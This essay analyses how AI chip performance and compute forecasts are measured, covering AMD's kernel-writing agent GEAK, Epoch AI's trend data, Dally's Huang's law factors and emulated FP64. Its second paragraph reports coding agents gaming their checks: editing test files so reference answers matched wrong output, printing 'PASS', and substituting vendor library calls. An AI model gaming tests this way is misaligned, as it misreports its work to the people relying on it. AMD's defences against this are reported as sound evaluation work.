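AMD has built much of what this requires and published most of it, as Shan and colleagues describe. Its agent GEAK writes and edits kernels in Triton or in HIP, AMD's version of CUDA C++. A second program, Hyperloom, measures which kernels take the most time in a running service and passes them to GEAK. Hyperloom keeps a new kernel only if it makes the whole service faster. The largest gain Shan and colleagues cite is 21.8%, on an MI355X, from rewriting the ordinary matrix layers of a model in MXFP8. If those layers took up half the running time, the new kernels would have to be about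 1.56 times as fast as the old ones to produce that gain.

The gains were much smaller for the grouped multiplications in mixture-of-experts models, where GEAK's speedup stalled at about 1.1 times. The 21.8% gain is relative to whatever kernels the service used before, so it doesn't show how the agent compares with a skilled engineer who has worked on the same kernel for months.

Much of the work went into checking the results. At one stage GEAK had been timing the original kernel instead of the agent's new one, so its scores didn't measure the agent's work. Agents could also edit the test files to make the reference answer match their own wrong output, so AMD added a mode that undoes such edits. Another AMD tool looks for programs that just print "PASS". It also bans calls to AMD's tuned libraries, because an agent asked to improve a Triton kernel can get a large speedup by calling the vendor's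 kernel instead. That substitution would especially mislead anyone trying to separate the effects of chips from those of vendor software, because the vendor's work would be counted as the AI's.

There is better evidence that agents shorten the time until a new model runs at all. SemiAnalysis uses Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, to set up InferenceX tests when a new model comes out. The agents start the tests, trace errors into vLLM or SGLang, and often write the fix with some guidance. Shan and colleagues say that a team of two and a half engineers could not have done this three to six months earlier. Many of the fixes were for AMD's chips. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, has described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's own inference software running on AMD hardware.

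A model that runs on its release day may still run slowly. AMD kept improving DeepSeek V4's performance on the MI355X for at least 47 days after the model came out. Supporting a new chip seems to take even longer. The MI455X has slightly better specifications than Rubin, with an 8-bit peak of 20 petaflops against 17.5, and 432 GB of memory against 288. But its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, while Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels. In July 2026, PyTorch's support for the MI455X was inactive in every released version, and many important kernels were missing or unfinished. SGLang's developers built a version for it every night but had no MI455X to test it on. AMD had planned to have nightly tests by that month but postponed them until October.

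AMD's trouble producing the racks caused part of the delay. But AMD had coding agents throughout and still fell behind schedule, so by mid-2026 the agents had not made a new architecture quick to support. Agents also need chips to test their kernels on. One engineer may run dozens of agents at a time, and AMD's programmers already complained that they didn't have enough GPUs. Shan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA's engineers have more than ten times as much stable capacity as AMD's. If access to chips limits the agents, they could widen NVIDIA's lead in software, even though AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open for them to work on.

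## What chip datasheets show

Every speed reported so far came from running a program, so it depended on who wrote the program's kernels and when. Peak throughput doesn't. The vendor calculates it by multiplying the number of processors on the chip $n$, the operations each can complete per clock cycle $k$, and the clock frequency $f$:

$$P = n \times k \times f$$

The H100, for example, has 132 streaming multiprocessors, and the Tensor Cores in each can do 4,096 operations per cycle in BF16. At 1.83 GHz, that gives the datasheet's peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Software doesn't enter this calculation, but it still complicates the use of peaks to track hardware progress across chips. A chip has a different peak for each number format, and the highest peaks need the most software before anyone can use them.

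### Epoch AI's trend series

The best-known series comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI trends. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) took peak throughput from the specification sheets of 47 chips that dated from 2010 to 2023 and were common in machine learning. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of peak throughput over time. If the line rises by $b$ per year in natural logarithms, throughput doubles every $\ln 2 / b$ years.

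FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years, which is about a twentyfold increase per decade. It grew at nearly the same rate in a larger set of 1,948 GPUs, most of them rarely used for machine learning.

By 2023, however, developers no longer trained large models mainly in FP32. The study's summary reports a gain of roughly 10 times from moving to 16-bit formats on Tensor Cores, while its main text reports about 8 times on average and 15 times for the H100. Even a gain of 8 times equals almost seven years of improvement at the FP32 trend rate.

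Shorter number formats explain only part of that gain. On the H100, ordinary FP32 instructions peak at 67 TFLOP/s, TF32 (a 19-bit format that runs on the Tensor Cores) at 495, and 16-bit formats at 990. The factor of 15 is therefore about 7.4 from moving to the Tensor Cores, with some loss of precision, multiplied by 2 from the shorter format. Both gains require a kernel that uses the matrix instructions.

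Epoch AI now has a database of over 180 accelerators, again with figures from datasheets. It supports several growth rates:

- When Epoch AI introduced the database, it put growth in the raw number of operations per second at around 20% per year, with further gains from Tensor Cores and shorter formats.
- In 16-bit operations, Epoch AI finds growth of 36% per year, which is again a doubling every 2.3 years.
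- Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, gives growth of about 1.6 times per year since 2015 for "raw machine learning performance" per chip.

Over ten years, these rates compound to factors of about 6, 22 and 110.

The database has one column for ordinary FP16 arithmetic and another for FP16 on Tensor Cores, but for some recent chips both columns contain the Tensor Core figure. From the H100 to the B200, the peak rises from 130 to 2,200 TFLOP/s in the ordinary column, a factor of 17, but only from 990 to 2,200 in the Tensor Core column, a factor of 2.2. If the line fitted to the 16-bit series includes these entries, some of its recent growth comes from switching from ordinary arithmetic units to Tensor Cores, which is partly a switch between two kinds of kernel.

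### One format or the fastest one

NVIDIA released the K20X, a Kepler chip, in November 2012. Its fastest format for AI was FP32, at 3.94 TFLOP/s. To show the effect of the format, the table compares the K20X with different lines of the H100's datasheet. The H100's release date, September 2022, comes from the database.

| H100 peak | TFLOP/s | Gain over the K20X | Growth per year | Doubling time |
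|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 17 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| TF32 | 495 | 130 | 63% | 1.4 years |
| FP16 on Tensor Cores | 990 | 250 | 75% | 1.2 years |
| FP8 | 1,980 | 500 | 88% | 1.1 years |
| FP8 with sparsity | about 4,000 | 1,000 | 102% | 1.0 year |

All five rows describe the same two chips. The first row is close to Epoch AI's long-run trend and the last matches the most enthusiastic accounts of GPU progress, so much of the disagreement about how fast chips improve is about what to count.

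FP32 throughput alone is an unsatisfactory measure of progress. It leaves out the Tensor Cores, which perform most of the computation in a modern model, and designers have largely stopped trying to improve it. From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, FP32 throughput rose from 67 to 80 TFLOP/s while 16-bit throughput rose 2.5-fold, so tracking only FP32 would miss most of the improvement.

A series that always uses the fastest format errs in the other direction, because it treats a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. It also counts a format from the day the chip ships, even if no training recipe exists yet. Blackwell's 4-bit peak entered such a series in 2024, but NVIDIA didn't use the format for its MLPerf training runs until late 2025. Growth from lower precision may also be running out. According to Epoch AI, developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, since common formats had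 already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

### Throughput per dollar

Estimates of progress per dollar also vary with the number format. An Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that FP32 throughput per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It also cites a 2019 estimate by Bergal, with doubling times of 4.4 years for FP32, 3.0 for FP16 and 1.8 for FP16 with fused multiply-add instructions. Over a decade, Bergal's rates would multiply throughput per dollar by about 5, 10 and 47. Epoch AI doubts the fastest rate, which is based on nine data points, and found that FP16 and FP32 improved at similar rates in its own data.

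To make number formats comparable, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. The H100's 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second then count the same as its 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's measured throughput. By this measure, NVIDIA's GB300 has roughly 200 times the throughput of the P100 from 2016. It costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so it provides 37 times the throughput per dollar.

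The next table shows that comparison recalculated with other measures. The 4-bit row is based on the assumption that the factor of 200 uses the GB300's 4-bit peak, because no other format's peak fits that factor.

| What the analyst counts | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 operations | 8.4 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 16-bit operations | 130 | 24 | 41% |
| Operations × bits | 200 | 37 | 48% |
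| Operations in the fastest format | 800 | 150 | 72% |

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts FP32 performance, but warns that training at lower precision can be faster and that software often adds large gains. The warning matters because FP32 performance per dollar rose only by a factor of 1.5 in the nine years from the P100 to the GB300.

A comparison can also mix number formats without disclosure. Epoch AI's overview says the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which requires about 100 times the throughput per chip. The ratio of the H100's 8-bit peak to the P100's 16-bit peak is 104, while the 16-bit ratio is only 52. The seventeenfold gain therefore seems to come from comparing 8-bit operations on the H100 with 16-bit operations on the P100. With 16-bit operations on both, the gain would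 be about ninefold.

The current headline figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is 49% growth per year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. It is an average that weights each chip by what buyers spent on it each quarter, so some of its growth reflects changes in what people bought. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell. It also uses production costs for Google's and Amazon's chips but sale prices for NVIDIA's, which makes Google's TPU v6e look about 2.5 times as cost-effective as a GB300. Epoch AI's overview gives a longer doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s.

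### Dally's account of Huang's law

"Huang's law" began as a claim about how fast programs run. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of chips, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said in 2018 that the company's GPUs had made molecular dynamics simulations 25 times as fast in five years. He compared this with a factor of 10 for Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. A simulation's speed depends on its code as well as the chip, so the factor of 25 included the effect of software.

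The chart that people now cite comes from Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, and uses peak performance figures from datasheets. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) showed single-chip inference performance rising 1,000-fold in ten years, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the chart to 5,000-fold in twelve. The axis is labeled "Int 8 TOPS" (trillions of 8-bit integer operations per second), but the quantity plotted changes over the period.

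| Chip | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Step | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | | FP32 |
| M40 | 6.84 | 1.7 | FP32 |
| P100 | 21.2 | 3.1 | FP16 |
| V100 | 125 | 5.9 | FP16 on Tensor Cores |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 261 | 2.1 | INT8 |
| A100 | 1,248 | 4.8 | INT8 with sparsity |
| H100 | 4,000 | 3.2 | FP8 with sparsity |
| B200 | 20,000 | 5.0 | FP4 with sparsity |

Each of the three largest steps coincides with a new kind of operation: the first matrix instruction, the first use of sparsity, and the first 4-bit format.

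Dally attributes the thousandfold gain to four factors:

$$\underbrace{16}_{\text{number formats}} \times \underbrace{12.5}_{\text{complex instructions}} \times \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{process}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{sparsity}} = 1{,}000$$

The factor of 16 is larger than the fourfold reduction in length from 32 bits to 8 because a multiplier has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. The energy it uses therefore grows roughly with the square of the length. Dally's table of energy use gives 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, a ratio of 15.5.

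Complex instructions also save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules however much arithmetic follows. A single 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. The arithmetic in an 8-bit matrix instruction uses 160 picojoules, so the same overhead adds less than a fifth.

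"Process" means the manufacturing technology, which moved from 28 nanometers to 5 over the period. For the 2024 version, Dally raised it from 2.5 to 3, doubled the factor for number formats to 32, and added a factor of 2 for die size:

$$32 \times 12.5 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 4{,}800$$

That is close to the chart's ratio of 5,076. The revised factors also explain the last step, from the H100 to the B200. The B200's stated peak is five times the H100's, and the factors give $2 \times 1.2 \times 2 = 4.8$ for a shorter number format, a better process and twice as much silicon, since the B200 joins two of the largest dies that can be made. Dally puts the twelve-year gain in efficiency at 1,250 times, which implies the chip also draws about four times as much power.

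### The missing line for software

Neither list includes software. Dally mentions that models have also become more efficient, but he doesn't count that in the thousandfold figure. The Chip Letter also notes that improvements in the implementation of hardware and software are missing.

The chart shows peak throughput, which a better kernel can't change. But three of the four original factors help users only if software takes advantage of them. A shorter number format needs a recipe for using it, a matrix instruction needs kernels that call it, and sparsity needs a model with zeros in the right places. Only the process factor speeds up old code more or less automatically, by making units faster or more numerous. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 13% of the thousandfold gain. The other 87% comes from the three factors that depend on software.

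The same code could not have run without the new circuits, so the factors don't show that software caused 87% of the gain, or how to divide the credit between the two.

Another slide in Dally's 2023 talk included a measurement of software gains. In the MLPerf Training benchmark, software updates had made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast, and the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 in its first results. If both maximums came from the same test, the H100 was 2.7 times as fast as an A100 with current software, and software accounted for nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In a chart of delivered speed, this 2.5-fold software gain would be as large as the gain from manufacturing process improvements over the whole decade.

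A proper software line would be the change in utilization, and it could be smaller than 1:

$$\text{delivered gain} = \text{peak gain} \times \frac{U_{\text{new}}}{U_{\text{old}}}$$

Two results from earlier in this history give a rough idea of its size. In the cuDNN tests of 2014, a Kepler K40 delivered 1.52 TFLOP/s on one convolution layer, out of a peak of 4.29. At the end of 2024, an H100 training GPT-3 in FP8 delivered 782 TFLOP/s. Delivered speed therefore rose about 510 times, while peak speed, with sparsity, rose about 920 times. With the software of January 2024, the H100 delivered 584 TFLOP/s, which would make the delivered gain about 380 times. Running one layer on one chip is very different from training a large model on 128 chips, so the delivered gains could easily be off by a factor of two. They still suggest that Kepler's successors delivered a gain in the hundreds, somewhat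 short of a thousand.

### Sparsity in stated peaks

Most of the shortfall in that estimate comes from sparsity. Since the A100, NVIDIA's Tensor Cores have been able to skip half the multiplications when two of every four neighboring weights are zero, which doubles the stated peak. Dally gives the H100's FP8 peak as 2 petaflops dense and 4 sparse, and his chart uses the sparse figure. The chart compares dense peaks for chips up to 2018 with sparse peaks for later ones. Counting only dense operations would reduce the thousandfold gain to about 500-fold.

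Epoch AI uses dense figures, which seem better for training because developers rarely train models with the pattern of zeros that sparse figures assume. The choice also affects calculated utilization, since the H100's 782 TFLOP/s is 39.5% of its dense peak but under 20% of its sparse peak.

Dividing a chip's sparse peak by two used to give its dense peak, but that no longer always works. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps reference pages on supercomputer hardware, lists Rubin's 4-bit peak as 35 petaflops dense and 50 sparse, a ratio of only 1.4. Rubin's sparse peak is 2.5 times the B200's, but its dense peak is about 3.5 times the B200's, because the B200's dense peak is about half its sparse peak of 20 petaflops.

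### Whether Huang's law depends on Moore's law

In 2020 the journalist Joel Hruska argued in ExtremeTech that Huang's law can't exist independently of Moore's law. He also thought eight years of data were too few, and that chip designers were using up the easy improvements. The Chip Letter replies that Huang's law depends only partly on Moore's law, citing the small process factor in Dally's list, but agrees that Huang's law will probably slow.

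Hruska's main objection is stronger than Dally's factor of 2.5 suggests. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, which is an elevenfold increase in a decade. Dally presumably counts only the gains in speed and energy that a better process gives each operation. But Tensor Cores, and the caches and data movers that supply them with data, also require transistors. If we credit the process with all the extra transistors, its share of the thousandfold gain rises from 13% to 35% on a logarithmic scale.

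For Huang's law to hold independently of Moore's law, chips would have to keep improving at this pace with a fixed number of transistors. They could do so for a while by replacing 32-bit units with 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, but this can't go on for long because a number format needs at least one bit.

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff, two computer architects at Princeton University, proposed a more systematic way to separate the two in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). They used the datasheets of thousands of chips to model how much computation a chip's physical resources would allow, given its manufacturing process, size and power limit. They then divided the observed improvement between two chips by the improvement that the model predicts:

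$$\text{specialization return} = \frac{\text{observed gain}}{\text{gain from transistors}}$$

If a new chip is 12 times as fast and its transistors alone would make it 8 times as fast, the return is 1.5. Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the method to video decoders, graphics chips, neural networks and Bitcoin miners. They concluded that the return would diminish as each field matured, so specialized chips would eventually reach the same limits as transistors.

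Epoch AI's trends allow a crude version of this calculation, using the transistor count alone because clock speeds showed no significant change. FP32 throughput rose about 20-fold per decade and transistor counts rose 11-fold, and dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.9. Replacing the FP32 gain with Dally's thousandfold gain raises the return to about 90. The number format changes the result by a factor of nearly 50, far more than any likely error in the transistor model.

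The return on specialization includes every gain that doesn't come from transistors, including gains from software. Software doesn't affect the result if the numerator is peak throughput, but if it is a measured speed, such as frames per second in a game or tokens per second in a language model, every driver and kernel improvement counts as a return on specialization. When a software update speeds up a single chip, the transistors don't change, so the denominator is 1 and the entire gain counts as specialization. The H100's gain of 1.59 during 2024 would be an example. The method separates transistors from everything else quite well, but it can't separate a better chip design from better code.

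### An index that adds memory and networking

Peak throughput also ignores memory and the links between chips, which often limit inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that includes both. Including them makes a large difference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit peak throughput grew 2.6-fold.

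A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes how the index works. The index covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and of 2026. A model calculates how many requests each chip could serve at once if every request had 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The chip must read the stored context repeatedly, so memory size and bandwidth matter more than in training. A GB300 scores 8 times as high as an H200 in this model, although its peak 8-bit performance is only 2.5 times as high.

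The index still assumes that software makes full use of the hardware. In a check on the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached about half of its calculated throughput. If an H200, with its more mature software, reached 80% of its calculated throughput, the real ratio between the two chips would be 5 instead of 8. An index of potential is still valid, but it overstates a chip's real performance most when the chip is new and its software is immature.

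### Emulated FP64

Peak figures normally don't depend on software, but some on Rubin's datasheet do. Ordinary throughput in FP64, the 64-bit format for scientific computing, fell from about 40 TFLOP/s on the B200 to 33 on Rubin. Lockwood's table also lists 200 TFLOP/s for Rubin under "Emulated DGEMM" (DGEMM is the standard name for 64-bit matrix multiplication). cuBLAS can reach this rate by building 64-bit results out of lower-precision multiplications. In FP32, Rubin's ordinary figure is 130 TFLOP/s and its emulated figure is 400.

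The method is called the Ozaki scheme. TechBriefly (2026) traces NVIDIA's version to a 2024 paper by researchers in Japan, who ran the scheme on 8-bit integer Tensor Cores. It works by cutting each matrix into slices. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, so eight slices of seven bits are enough to hold it. After scaling, the two matrices become

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{8} 2^{-7i} A_i, \qquad B = \sum_{j=1}^{8} 2^{-7j} B_j$$

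and their product is a sum of products of slices:

$$AB = \sum_{i,j} 2^{-7(i+j)} A_i B_j$$

Each $A_i B_j$ involves only small integers, which a Tensor Core can multiply and add without rounding. The library can skip any of the 64 products that are too small to affect the result, which leaves 36. Emulation saves time if the chip does small-integer multiplications more than about 36 times as fast as FP64 ones.

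On Rubin, 8-bit integers would no longer be fast enough. Lockwood lists their peak as 250 trillion operations per second, and dividing by 36 gives about 7 trillion, well below the chip's ordinary FP64 throughput. The figure of 200 must therefore rely on another format, most likely TI16, which NVIDIA added for this purpose. In *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, Mukunoki (2025) instead adapted the scheme to FP8 Tensor Cores and showed how to avoid FP64 instructions entirely.

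The FP32 figure is easier to reproduce. NVIDIA's method splits each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers, so one multiplication becomes nine. Rubin's 16-bit peak is about 4,000 TFLOP/s, and a ninth of that is 444, slightly above the 400 in the table. The factor of nine comes from the library's algorithm, so if NVIDIA's programmers could reduce it to six, the same chip could have an emulated peak of over 600 TFLOP/s.

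The emulated peak also depends on the accuracy the user chooses. NVIDIA reports that emulation made Quantum Espresso, a program for simulating materials, 1.5 times as fast on a Blackwell server card at the default accuracy, and nearly 3 times as fast with 39 significant bits. In the sketch above, 39 bits need six slices and 21 products instead of 36, which raises the throughput. In a talk on NVIDIA's math libraries, Bayraktar (2025) said that users have to switch emulation on, and that safeguards return to the ordinary hardware when emulation might give wrong results. cuBLAS also uses the ordinary method for small matrices, where it is faster.

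NVIDIA's Dan Ernst defends labeling emulated throughput as FP64. "It's still FP64," he told reporters, just constructed in a different way. That is reasonable for a user who multiplies large matrices and gets results as accurate as before, but the distinction matters for a trend series. From the B200 to Rubin, FP64 throughput fell by 17% without emulation or rose fivefold with it. The fivefold rise would also compare a new chip with emulation to an old one without it, although NVIDIA's tests show that emulation speeds up large multiplications on Blackwell too. Vendors' launch comparisons have the same mismatch, but an analyst would expect a datasheet to describe only the hardware.

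## How forecasts of computing power treat vendor software

Forecasters who estimate how much computing power AI developers will have in 2030 can't time programs on chips that don't exist yet. They usually extend trends in spending and in the peak speeds listed on chip datasheets, then adjust for the fraction of peak speed that real programs reach. Vendor software affects more than one step of this calculation, so forecasters can easily leave it out or count it twice.

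### The forecasting chain

The usual calculation starts with the number of physical operations $C$ that a developer can spend on a training run:

$$C = S \times p \times U \times t$$

Here $S$ is spending on chips, $p$ is peak throughput per dollar, $U$ is utilization and $t$ is the length of the run. Multiplying by algorithmic efficiency $A$, relative to a base year, gives effective compute:

$$E = C \times A$$

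Effective compute is roughly the number of operations a developer would have needed to get an equally good model with the base year's methods.

Running 10,000 H100s for 100 days at full utilization in BF16 would yield $8.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The next table applies the utilization that NVIDIA reached on GPT-3 in 2024.

| Software and format | Utilization | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
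| January 2024, BF16 | 34% | $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
| December 2024, BF16 | 54% | $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| December 2024, FP8 | 39.5% | $6.8 \times 10^{25}$ |

The developer spends the same money on the same chips in all three cases. Faster kernels raise $U$. A new format raises the peak that programs can use, so it is counted in $p$, although it often lowers $U$.

Neither change reduces the number of operations a model needs, which is what $A$ usually measures. Multiplying two matrices takes as many multiplications and additions in FP8 as in BF16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel from 2022, as an example of an advance that saves time and energy without changing operation counts.

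Forecasters often use "software" to mean $A$ alone, which causes confusion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines AI software progress as reducing the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. NVIDIA's libraries don't fit that definition, so a forecast with separate terms for hardware and software may have no term for vendor software.

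### Gains left out

A forecast that holds utilization constant omits any gain from better kernels. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* objects that compute models track a theoretical ceiling instead of the performance users get. This is a fair criticism of the level of computing power such models report, but a constant gap between the ceiling and real performance doesn't affect the growth rate. If chips always ran at 40% utilization, a forecast of peak performance would overstate computing power by the same factor of 2.5 each year and still get the growth rate right.

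Epoch AI looked for a trend in utilization when it analyzed why training compute had grown. Among the 22 models for which it had estimates, utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 per year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute. It left utilization out of its final breakdown because the sample and the trend were both small. Still, a factor of 1.1 per year compounds to 1.6 over five years, and 1.2 compounds to 2.5.

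The H100's utilization rose by a factor of 1.59 in one year, much faster than this. Both figures can be right, because developers keep moving to new chips whose software is less mature. In MLPerf's test with Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the GB200 reached about 39% utilization when Hopper was at about 45%. A laboratory can improve its code on each chip every year and still get nearly the same utilization on every new generation.

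According to Epoch AI's current dashboard, training costs have grown 3.5-fold per year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, slightly more than the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports for training compute. This rough check suggests that utilization has not risen, but the figures cover different periods, and rounding alone could hide an increase by a factor of 1.1.

### Gains counted twice

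The opposite error is to count utilization twice. Delivered speed already includes utilization, so if peak throughput per dollar grows by a factor $p$ and utilization by a factor $u$, delivered speed per dollar grows by $p \times u$. A forecaster who starts from that trend and multiplies by a separate trend for better kernels gets $p \times u^2$.

Trends in dollar costs combine even more sources of progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) report that the cost of training an image model to the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, among entries to DawnBench, a public contest for cheap and fast training. They attribute the drop to better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing, and higher utilization. In their own measurements, the operations needed for the same accuracy fell tenfold. Multiplying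 the two figures to get a gain of 1,840 would count the better algorithms twice. Dividing them leaves a factor of roughly 18 for everything else. This estimate is rough because the tenfold gain took about four years, while the price fell much faster.

Forecasts that use token prices can also count software gains twice. By NVIDIA's figures, the cost of running gpt-oss-120b on a B200 fell by a factor of 5.5 in two months, while software and serving methods raised throughput about fivefold. The throughput gain is the main reason for the lower cost, so multiplying the two would overstate the gain as about 27-fold. Long-run trends in the price of a given level of quality also include algorithmic progress, because smaller models come to match the quality of larger ones.

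Double counting can also come from the data on past models. If a developer publishes a model's number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, researchers can estimate the operations as $6ND$ without knowing the utilization. Otherwise they may have to multiply the chips' peak throughput by the length of the run and an assumed utilization. If they assumed 34% for the cluster described above, which actually reached 54%, they would record $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations for a model that took $4.6 \times 10^{25}$. The model would then look 1.59 times as efficient as it was. NVIDIA's better kernels would appear as algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who added a separate trend for utilization would count them again.

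### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Studies of algorithmic efficiency hold some level of performance fixed and ask how quickly the operations needed to reach it fall.

Hernandez and Brown used as their benchmark the accuracy of AlexNet, the image model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. They trained later models until each one matched it, counting the operations per image and the number of images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. It therefore took 44 times less computation to train, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

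The result depends on how long the original model trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown say they don't account for lower precision, higher GPU utilization or improved kernels, so their $A$ doesn't overlap with vendor software.

They then calculated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million from 2012 to 2018, combining a 300,000-fold increase in physical operations with a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Their chart divides the 300,000-fold increase into Moore's law and a remainder labeled as money and parallelization. Any gain from Tensor Cores, 16-bit formats or better versions of cuDNN beyond what Moore's law would predict is counted in that remainder, where it looks like higher spending.

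For language models, Ho and colleagues held perplexity fixed in their 2024 study. They fitted an equation for a model's prediction error $L$ to data on 231 models:

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-g_N (Y - Y_0)} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

The error falls as the number of parameters $N$ or training tokens $D$ grows. It also falls with the publication year $Y$, which stands for better methods. Because compute is about $6ND$, the rate at which methods save compute is the sum of two terms:

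$$\frac{g_N}{\alpha} + \frac{g_D}{\beta} \approx \frac{0.004}{0.068} + \frac{0.036}{0.040} \approx 0.96 \text{ per year}$$

That is a gain of 2.6 times per year. The study's median estimate is that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Nearly all of the gain comes from the data term, but the equation can't be used to separate better use of data from better data. The separate estimates for $g_N$ and $g_D$ are also too noisy to rely on heavily.

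The study's introduction lists FlashAttention among algorithmic improvements, but a faster kernel can't change $N$ or $D$. It could affect the result indirectly by making longer contexts practical, since models predict text better with more context. A rough calculation in the study suggests that the yearly reduction in error from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Some of the benefit of faster kernels may therefore already be included in $A$.

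In late 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced perplexity with a capability score. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale and related each model's score to its training operations $F$:

$$\text{score} = k \ln F + b$$

Models from the same family, such as Meta's first Llama models, share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale, so they show how much the score rises with compute. This gives $k \approx 0.168$. Among leading models, $b$ then rose by 0.297 per year, so the operations needed for a fixed score fell by

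$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6 \text{ times per year}$$

The estimate is very uncertain because only three families had enough data, and their rates differ. The rate is 4 for the Llama 2 family and 20 for the Llama 3.1 family. With confidence intervals, the range is 1 to 50.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested individual changes instead of fitting trends to published models. Its researchers trained small models with and without each change, then extrapolated across several orders of magnitude to the largest models from 2023. They accounted for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times per year. The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, untested changes, or errors in the extrapolation.

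Their results also challenge the formula $E = C \times A$, which treats $C$ and $A$ as independent. At $10^{16}$ operations, algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold, because the largest improvements help large models more. If chip supplies limited $C$, measured growth in $A$ would probably slow too. The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. The same series of mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% per year relative to an older type of network, the LSTM, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

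In Epoch AI's review of this literature, the author's best guess is growth of about 10 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than most of the studies' estimates, partly because it includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. The review attributes much of the progress to better data. It also gives weight to Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 study assumed all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, growth might be as much as 9 times slower.

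| Study | What it holds fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity on standard texts | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6 (1 to 50) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Prediction error, relative to an LSTM | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's review | Capability, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) |

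None of these studies holds running time or cost fixed. A forecaster can therefore multiply their rates by a trend in utilization without counting kernel improvements twice, provided the operation counts behind those rates are correct.

### H100-equivalents

Forecasters add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many AI chips companies have sold, divides each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

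The number format used to define the unit has changed. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) used 16-bit peaks. Epoch AI now uses 8-bit peaks because it believes that major laboratories widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. It says the choice rarely matters, since halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak. However, the choice matters a lot for Rubin. The table compares dense peaks for three chips.

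| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | Each chip's fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 7.6 |
| Rubin | about 4 | 8.8 | about 18 |

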